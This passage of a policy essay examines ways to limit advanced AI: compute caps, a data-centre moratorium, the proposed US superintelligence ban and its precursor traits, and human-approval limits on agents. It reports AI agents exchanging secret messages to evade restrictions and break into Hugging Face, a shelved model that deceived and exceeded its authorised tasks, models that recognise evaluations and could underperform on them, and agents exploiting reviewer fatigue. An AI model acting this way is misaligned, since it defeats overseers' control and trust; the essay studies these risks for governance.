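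The lower the cap, the more intrusive the enforcement has to be. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 290 days takes 100,000 chips, and a data centre of that size uses too much land and electricity to hide. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes 100 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building. Aguirre, who proposes a higher cap, can therefore plausibly say that checking compliance would involve only a handful of large companies. Scher and colleagues propose a lower cap, which would require finding the chips that people already own. They doubt that remote controls would work on chips in unknown places, since an owner could decline to install the new firmware.

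MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s, just inside the treaty's limit, would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full rated speed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, they would take nearly five years.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one way to do this without looking at the operator's code or data. A sensor recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing to a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work, while the chip sat idle, trained a model or ran one. Kimpson trained the monitoring software only on the permitted work, which was idling and running a model. The software then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised in any of five ways. However, an operator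 who secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work can make the monitor miss later training without raising any alarm.

### Whether today's models already exceed the caps

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 66 times as much compute as MIRI's draft would allow. The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times MIRI's limit but half of Aguirre's.

The largest training runs may have since passed Aguirre's cap. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use between 2 and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's method of counting would give even higher totals, because it includes the compute of other models that wrote training data, which the usual estimates leave out. A cap meant to stop future systems may therefore forbid some current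 ones, and their developers would lobby hard against it.

Proposals in this field become outdated quickly. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium on AI development above 10²⁴ FLOP, partly because the vast majority of development used far less. Two years later, MIRI chose the same threshold, which dozens of models had already exceeded.

### A halt to new data centres

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would cap the supply of compute instead of its use. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States from the day it became law. The ban would cover any site that its operator uses to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

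The halt would last until Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses and local consent to new data centres, among other things. Until then, the bill would forbid exporting computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws.

The bill would let existing data centres keep operating and would set no limit on the size of a training run. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 20-megawatt site can hold about 14,000 chips, enough for a training run to pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about three weeks. A company with several finished sites could also train a larger model by taking chips from other work. The moratorium would still slow the growth of the largest models.

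The bill doesn't define "upgrading". If the word covers replacing old chips with faster ones, the computing power of existing American sites could hardly grow. If it doesn't, companies could keep adding compute inside the same buildings.

### More capability from the same compute

The most serious objection to a fixed cap is that developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of compute. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a cap of C admits systems that would take

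C × gᵗ

to train with today's methods. With threefold gains, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP admits in two years what would now take 9 × 10²⁷.

Threefold gains are at the low end of the estimates. Barnett cites figures from 3 to 60 times a year, and at the top rate two years would multiply the effective cap by 3,600. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A cap might slow these gains, since researchers use large training runs to test new methods, but it wouldn't stop people from using small runs to look for better algorithms.

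One reply is to keep lowering the cap. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to it. However, a falling cap gradually turns a scheme like Aguirre's into one like MIRI's. If efficiency tripled every year, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁴ within a little over six years to keep out the systems that 10²⁷ FLOP can produce today. At the fastest estimated rate, the regulator would have to do this within 20 months. Regulators would then have to look for groups of a hundred chips, and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

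They would therefore restrict research as well. Their treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and allow only approved techniques in training runs above 10²² FLOP. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Restricting research burdens a free society far more than counting chips does, and they acknowledge that it is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would also work less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

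Without limits on research, a compute cap would probably only delay more capable AI. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under MIRI's 10²⁴ limit in just under six years. With sixtyfold yearly gains, it would take about eighteen months. A delay of a few years could be very valuable if governments used it to prepare, but permanently limiting capability would require more than a fixed compute cap.

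### Longer thinking, distillation and scattered chips

A cap on training compute alone would miss the gains developers can get by letting a finished model work longer on each question. Aguirre therefore counts all the compute behind an output, including the compute used to answer the question. This rule still leaves a lot of room. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could use the same amount again on a single answer. At 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, that is 250 trillion tokens, which the rate cap would only spread over 58 days.

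MIRI's draft lets people run existing models. Barnett suggests that a dangerous amount of extra thinking may require a large cluster, which regulators would already be monitoring. That is reasonable for now, but the efficiency gains that weaken a training cap could also shrink the cluster needed. Running a model is also harder to police than training one. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on just a few. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, containing it means watching even small groups of chips and accounting for every copy of the weights. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before training.

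Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can give the small model much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. Aguirre's rule adds the larger model's training compute to the small model's total, so developers could not legally use distillation to get around the cap.

That rule would be hard to enforce because a chip's meter records how many operations the chip has done but not who or what wrote the training text. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a strict reading would add the compute of older models to the total of almost any new one. Aguirre stops the count where a person has significantly changed the material. That keeps the totals manageable, but a developer could pay people to edit AI-written text and then argue that the changes were significant.

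A cap is also harder to enforce when training is spread across many places. Training normally happens in large data centres because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, but newer methods exchange much less. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The same review also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who says that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure.

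Mueller's conclusion goes too far for now, because training a leading model still takes many specialised chips, which governments can track from the factory. MIRI did have to repair its draft treaty, though. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the treaty now limits the memory of an unregistered group of chips as well as its speed, with a memory cap of 1,280 gigabytes, equal to 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model on scattered chips and require five times as many sites. More sites mean more technicians who might report the project and more purchases for investigators to trace.

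According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of enforcement methods, chips that a regulator already monitors remain fairly easy to control as AI development requires smaller clusters, but finding hidden chips eventually becomes intractable. The timing of chip registration therefore matters more than the exact level of the cap, because governments that register chips while large clusters are still necessary will have fewer unknown ones to search for later.

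### Compute as a measure of danger

*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, objects that compute measures neither capability nor risk. A smaller model trained on better data can outperform a larger one, and the harm a system does depends on how it is used as well as what it can do. A compute cap also lets any system below it act without supervision.

MIRI and Aguirre accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. They argue that a treaty needs a number inspectors can check in advance, and that there is no better one. A ban defined by ability would match the danger more closely, but regulators might learn of a violation only after the dangerous model existed. The argument is strongest for superintelligence, which developers would probably need very large amounts of computing to build, at least with present methods, and weaker for narrow systems that could do great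 harm with much less computing.

Lawmakers can partly correct for this by setting different thresholds for different kinds of model. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. MIRI's draft, by contrast, allows exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology. The experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which had 166 participants, generally favoured several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. A single worldwide cap on training compute would do little about a small model that helps someone design a pathogen.

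## Banning abilities: superintelligence and its listed precursors

A law can also cap capability by naming the ability it forbids. It might ban any system that outperforms people at most mental work, or any system that can help design a biological weapon. The ban would apply even to systems small and efficient enough to stay below a cap on computing power. But someone has to define the forbidden ability precisely enough for a court to apply, and then find out whether a given model has it.

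### The October 2025 statement

The best-known call for such a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on October 22, 2025. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It says the prohibition should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

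By the end of the month, the Future of Life Institute had collected almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

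The two conditions for lifting the ban address different concerns. Scientific consensus on control would address the danger of human extinction, but the statement also mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, which a perfectly controllable superintelligence could still cause. Requiring public buy-in gives people a say on those. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or whether public support would be measured by a poll or a vote. Meeting both conditions wouldn't automatically end the ban, because they are only minimum requirements.

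The statement is too short to include much argument. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give a fuller argument for stopping superintelligence in *The Problem*, an essay for MIRI. They see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. They think a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the result would be lethal. They cite the game of Go as evidence that machines can pass people quickly, since AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

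Go is good evidence that AI can surpass human ability, but weaker evidence of how quickly it will do so in general. A Go program can play itself millions of times and learn from a clear win or loss after each game. Much of general competence can't be scored this way, and METR found that AI progress is more uneven where success depends on judgment. But if general ability rose as quickly as ability in Go did, a law that applied only once a system surpassed people would have very little time to work. That is the main reason to also ban the earlier abilities that serve as warning signs.

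### Two definitions of superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) would write such a ban into American law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23.

The Act defines superintelligence in two ways, and the first definition changed between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their plan, included systems that match people. In the bill as introduced, that definition requires a system to outperform people, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, made independence part of its definition, according to a summary on Congress Docket.

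| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Definition includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance |
| Sponsors' summary, September 3, 2026 | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks |
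| S. 5493, September 23, 2026 | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |

A chatbot that equals ordinary people in law, medicine and programming could arguably have met the September 3 definition. Under the later wording, it would have to beat people in most domains. Whether a system meets that test would still depend largely on whether a court compares it with an average adult, a trained professional or the best person in each field, since today's leading models would do very differently against each.

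The sponsors' summary also covers a system that someone can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Otherwise, a developer could keep a model legal by training it to refuse certain tasks or by leaving out the tools it needs to perform them. But this wording also means that a model's legal status may depend on ways to modify it that other people discover later.

The Act's second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Such a system could be worse than people at most tasks, provided it was good enough at the few that a takeover requires. Nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so an inspector would have to infer it from skills such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. People disagree about how much of each a takeover would need.

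### The precursor traits

The Act would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The libertarian magazine Reason, quoting the bill, reports that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. The sponsors also mentioned banning systems that can subvert shutdown commands in their September 3 announcement.

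Some of these are plain abilities, while others are on the list because of what a system might do without permission.

| Trait | Mainly about | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Ability | It matters even if people direct every experiment |
| Helping to design weapons | Ability | A person supplies the intention and carries out the plan |
| Hacking into computers | Ability, with some independence | Security staff use the same skill with permission |
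| Deceiving humans | Both | Writing a convincing lie is a skill, but the fear is that a system will mislead its own overseers |
| Modifying its own functions | Independence | The danger is a system that changes itself without anyone's approval |
| Subverting shutdown commands | Independence | The system would be overriding a human decision |

The Act would work as a capability limit even for the traits that concern independence. It would forbid any system that can rewrite its own code without a person's approval, even if a person approved every change. An autonomy limit would forbid a company only from letting the system make those changes without approval. Under the Act, an inspector would have to establish what the system can do, whatever its owner permits.

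This makes the trait of modifying its own functions broad. A coding agent with a terminal can often edit the software that runs it, such as the scripts that choose its tools or store its notes. If those count as its functions, many ordinary agents have the trait. Removing the agent's write access would prevent the edits, but a court might decide that the underlying model still had the capacity. Deception is similarly broad, because any chatbot that can play a liar in a detective story can produce a convincing falsehood.

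### What the Act would forbid

According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one precursor trait. Deployment includes internal use, so a company couldn't keep a banned model in-house and use it to design the next one, as it could under a rule that applied only at release. The funding ban would affect investors, and the possession ban could affect anyone who downloaded an open-weight model that turned out to have a listed trait.

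A separate, temporary pause would cover advanced AI systems, which the bill's official summary defines by compute. As Stan explains, the pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, the threshold for the EU's extra duties. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would depend partly on politics, because Congress could refuse to fund the department and a president could leave its posts empty.

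After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department, assisted by an advisory board of experts, would monitor leading systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements.

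Removing an ability may be the hardest of these tasks. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the knowledge in its weights, so someone who wants to be sure the ability is gone may have to discard the model and train another without the material that taught the ability.

An individual who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could be forcibly dissolved, a punishment known as the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In general, a person acts recklessly by knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer who had good reason to suspect a forbidden ability could face criminal penalties for continuing without checking.

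The Act has not become law. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in *Fortune*, said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement in the next Congress. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), in *Time*, reported that a bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligence.

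### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies are already losing control of their products and should not make them more powerful. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies heavily on the OpenAI security test that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. More than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and cooperated to get around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The sponsors also mention that people have used AI to create new viruses, which they take as a sign that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

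Some people in the industry agree with them. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people shouldn't gamble on which. Speaking only for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

The OpenAI incident supports some parts of the Act better than others. Agents that weren't superintelligent caused it, in a test that OpenAI had failed to isolate. It is direct evidence for addressing present-day hacking skills, and equally for stricter isolation or approval rules. The case for a permanent ban on superintelligence also needs the premise that control will keep falling behind as ability grows. Sanders accepts this premise and points out that industry leaders themselves say the technology is escaping their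 control. If they are right, waiting for a superintelligence to cause a disaster would be a very dangerous way to test the premise.

### Whether today's models would be illegal

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are developing now. He points out that the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get past restrictions to hack into computers. Both are traits listed in the bill. He also complains that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

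Schlangen cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen writes that lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

A defender of the bill could reply that automating the process of AI research means automating all of it, including choosing questions and judging results. Current models might not meet that standard, since METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed for them useful. Under this narrower reading, some systems would not count as automating research, but the bill also covers systems that only accelerate it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it is even harder to argue that current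 systems lack the hacking trait.

If Schlangen is right and every leading model has a precursor trait, the department could not approve any of them, and the Act's temporary pause would in effect be permanent for all of them. The pause and the charters were designed on the assumption that some advanced models would be legal once the department had written its rules. Developers could avoid a permanent pause only by removing the traits, which may be impossible without making a model much worse at ordinary programming.

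Supporters might welcome that result, since Sanders has said he wants to pause the development of increasingly powerful AI immediately. But Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The precursor list could do the most harm in medicine. A narrow program for designing useful drugs isn't a superintelligence, because it doesn't beat people in most domains. Yet the same knowledge of how molecules affect the body can help someone design a chemical weapon, so the bill could ban the program under a strict reading of "uplift".

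Congress could fix much of this by setting thresholds. For example, the Act could cover only systems that give "substantial" help to someone without expert training, or it could name a test that a model must pass before the law treats it as able to automate research. The Act would then cover less, but developers would have a clearer idea of what it prohibits.

### A permanent ban by one country

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, opposed the plan within hours of its announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also objects that the plan focuses on hypothetical dangers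 at the expense of present ones, and that its naivety about benchmarking would leave authoritarians room to "play games with the rules".

President Trump also describes AI as a race, and told the United Nations in the week the sponsors introduced the bill that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". MIRI's argument implies instead that the country that builds a superintelligence first gains nothing if nobody can control it. The disagreement is mostly about whether the winner would stay in control. A one-country ban will look like surrender to people who think it would, but those who expect the winner to lose control will want their own country to stop even if others carry on.

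The sponsors respond to the criticism that the United States would be acting alone by directing the government to seek agreements with other countries and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad, but the domestic ban wouldn't wait for those agreements. Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says the sponsors "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Roll Call reports that he had earlier urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

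Under the Act, only Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence, however good the evidence of safety became. Marcus recommends a good alternative, worded by Anthony Aguirre. Narrow tools could continue, as could systems well below the current frontier in software development, cyber skills and autonomy. Systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy would be legal only once their developers had shown a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee those systems. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a reason to work on safety.

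Aguirre's wording is closer to the 2025 statement because both make the ban conditional, but Aguirre's doesn't require public consent. An authority that judged only safety could approve a system that most people didn't want.

### Company thresholds

AI companies already use named abilities as triggers in their own safety rules. A company might decide, for instance, that a model able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon needs tighter security and filters on its answers. It tests each new model for that ability and, if the model has it, must add the safeguards before release. If the company can't make the model safe, it is supposed to stop. Under the Act, by contrast, the same discovery is evidence of an offence.

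Company rules are easier to revise than a statute when a test proves useless, and they let people use a capable model once it has enough protection. Their weakness is that the company sets the threshold, runs the test and loses money if the model fails it. The sponsors quote promises by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Meta to "stop development" if a system became too dangerous to operate safely. In 2023, Anthropic similarly pledged to pause or delay its models. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these pledges, and Casar says letting companies set rules by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

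Five days after the sponsors introduced the bill, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

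OpenAI's decision to shelve the model counts against the claim that company rules never stop anything. But OpenAI shelved it because of how it behaved, and a model can behave badly without crossing a threshold for hacking or weapons design. A ban on abilities would not have applied unless the model also had a listed trait. The decision also didn't halt development for long, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

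### What tests can miss

Both the Act and the company rules depend on finding out what a model can do. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way, allowed too little time or left out a tool. Users may later find a better prompt or build better scaffolding around the same weights.

Chance also hides abilities. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that testers see no success in n attempts is

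P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task in 1 percent of attempts, testers who try it 100 times will miss the ability about 37 percent of the time. They need about 300 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing a success. A criminal who can run the model thousands of times and recognise a working answer will almost certainly get one. Tests of long or expensive tasks rarely include hundreds of attempts. METR, for example, gives each agent six tries at a task.

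Enforcing a law about superintelligence would also require test tasks hard enough to separate the best systems from one another and from people. METR's older tasks stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours. To apply the phrase "most domains", regulators would also need a list of domains. Today's models would look much closer to superintelligence on a list dominated by mathematics and programming than on one dominated by physical skills and long-term management, so companies would have a strong incentive to dispute what the list includes.

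Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that in 96 percent of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure comes from tests of behaviour, not ability, and it doesn't show that the model cheated. But a model that can tell a test from real use could deliberately perform badly on a test of a forbidden skill. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted.

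A ban strengthens developers' incentive to overlook forbidden abilities. Under the Act, a developer that searched thoroughly and found one could lose the model and perhaps the company. The penalty for recklessness discourages developers from deliberately not looking, but they could still run respectable tests that were slightly too weak to detect the ability. Independent testers would have less reason to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model law from December 4, 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright.

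Aguirre's wording goes further by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive test would keep a powerful system off the market. This deals with abilities that testers know they might have missed. It works less well against a model that recognises the test and gives a clean result, because that result looks just like the evidence of safety the developer was asked to provide. The authority would also need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaved in real work when nobody had told it that it was being checked.

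## Limiting what an AI system may do without human approval

An autonomy limit avoids the hardest problem with banning abilities, which is finding out what a model can do. An inspector only has to check whether a person made or approved a decision.

These limits take five main forms. The table applies each of them to an imaginary agent that handles a firm's bills.

| Form of limit | What the billing agent does | How it can fail |
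|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends which bills to pay, and a clerk pays them | The clerk follows the advice without reading it |
| Approval before every action | Prepares each payment and waits for the clerk | The clerk approves everything out of habit |
| Approval for listed actions | Pays regular suppliers but asks about new ones | A harmful action isn't on the list |
| Limits on tools, money or time | Spends up to $500 a day from one account until Friday | Many small harms fit inside the limits |
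| Human override | Pays everything, and the clerk can halt or reverse a payment | The clerk notices too late |

A spending limit is the only one of these that works when nobody is paying attention, because the bank refuses any payment over the limit, provided the agent can't change the limit itself. The other four require a person to notice something, so their value depends on how much that person has to read and how well they understand it.

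### One task at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an imaginary agent that works on the user's computer and can browse the web, run code and write documents. At each of the paper's five levels of autonomy, the user asks the agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator and plans the work. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report if asked, and offers to complete lines of code while the user analyses a dataset. It does nothing that the user hasn't requested or accepted.

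At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might leave the reading to the agent but handle the hypotheses and data themselves. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its share of the work.

At level 3 the user becomes a consultant. The agent plans and does the work but asks the user which areas of the literature to explore and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause the agent, comment and ask for changes, but may not be able to take over directly.

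A level 4 agent treats the user as an approver. The user says beforehand which actions need permission, such as logging in to a website. The agent chooses its own sources and datasets, and returns to the user only when it needs a password or a sign-off. It might ask the user to confirm that the report should be a casual document in bullet points, whereas a level 3 agent would have asked what kind of report the user wanted.

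At level 5 the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise change what the agent does. The agent delivers a finished report with its own code and charts. The essay accepts that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but suggests they could be justified where the material is so complex that human involvement would introduce errors, or where the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world.

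The levels help lawmakers because "human involvement" can mean very different things. At level 4, a company could truthfully say that a person is involved, although by then the agent has made almost every choice that shapes the result.

### Autonomy certificates

The essay proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. A developer would submit a working agent along with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could read the certificate.

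Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a tool for editing databases, for example, the certificate would need renewing. This suits agents better than certifying the model alone, since the same weights can run at any of the five levels.

The proposed test is less convincing. Testers would first run the agent without help and rate it level 5 if it succeeded often enough. Otherwise, they would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it did. This measures how much help an agent needs, so an agent that never asks permission and botches its work would get a low autonomy rating, even though it might be the kind that needs restraining. A regulator would also have to test whether the agent stops when it is supposed to, including when stopping means failing the task.

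Many of the safety thresholds that AI companies use depend on whether a model can complete some task alone, such as earning its own revenue. The essay argues that an agent that can do this alone and one that needs a user to click "approve" once pose similar risks, because an approval only reduces risk if the person might refuse.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building agents at the top of the scale, because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI's models broke into in 2026.

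Their scale ranks systems by which parts of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the output determines which of two paths the program takes. At the third, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth it also decides what to do next and whether to continue. People decide which functions exist at every level except the highest, where a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

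The paper's best argument is that agents that write their own code are harder to secure. When developers control the code an agent can use, they can block certain actions in advance, such as contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can find a way to take those actions that nobody thought to block. Steps that look safe individually can also cause harm in combination, which makes it hard to list every action that should be forbidden.

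The paper draws its evidence from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and sorts it under values such as privacy, accuracy and safety. This evidence shows how harm could rise with autonomy but doesn't measure how much it does. The paper accepts that some benefits rise too, because a more autonomous agent needs less guidance. It finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but the many people now using coding agents would dispute that.

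What a ban on fully autonomous agents would cover depends on how the law defines them. In a table, Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that creates and executes code. That would include a coding agent that shows its user every script and waits for permission to run it, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would place at level 4 or lower. Elsewhere in the paper, they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a sealed test environment. A law based on the table would ban most coding agents, while one based on the narrower definition would mainly require developers to confine them.

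The paper ends with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Someone approving an AI agent's actions often has no second source of information to check against the agent's own account of what it is about to do.

### What an overworked reviewer catches

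Approving every action sounds like the safest arrangement, but it can let more harm through than approving a few. The following numbers are invented. An agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and one in 500 is harmful, which makes two harmful actions a day. One person reviews them all in an eight-hour shift and has about 29 seconds for each. If N is the number of actions, h the share that are harmful and c the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, then

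harm that gets through = N × h × (1 − c)

Suppose the reviewer catches 40 percent of the harmful actions, so 1.2 get through each day. If the firm doubles the agent's work without hiring anyone, the reviewer has 14 seconds per action and might catch only 20 percent. Then 3.2 harmful actions would get through each day, nearly three times as many.

The firm could instead go back to 1,000 actions and send the reviewer only the riskiest ones. Some harmful actions would never reach the reviewer, but the reviewer would have more time for the actions that did.

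| Actions reviewed per day | Harmful actions among them | Catch rate | Harmful actions that get through, of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 40% | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 95% | 1.05 |

With these numbers, the middle option is best. The result depends on how well the firm can pick out the risky actions and how steeply the reviewer's attention falls.

Evidence from other fields supports the falling catch rate. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders about their patients. Clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner,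 2005) tested people who looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff inspect luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Harmful actions are rarer still in the invented example, at one in 500.

Neither experiment involved AI agents, so neither gives the real curve for approving an agent's actions. Anthropic's figures suggest that people do tire of approving them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible use of attention when mistakes are easy to undo,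 though it offers little protection against a payment or an email that nobody can take back.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the worse possibility that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit this fatigue to gradually persuade the user to approve riskier actions. Choosing which actions to send for review is also difficult. If the agent chooses, it can misjudge a harmful action as safe and not send it to the reviewer.

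### Oversight duties in law

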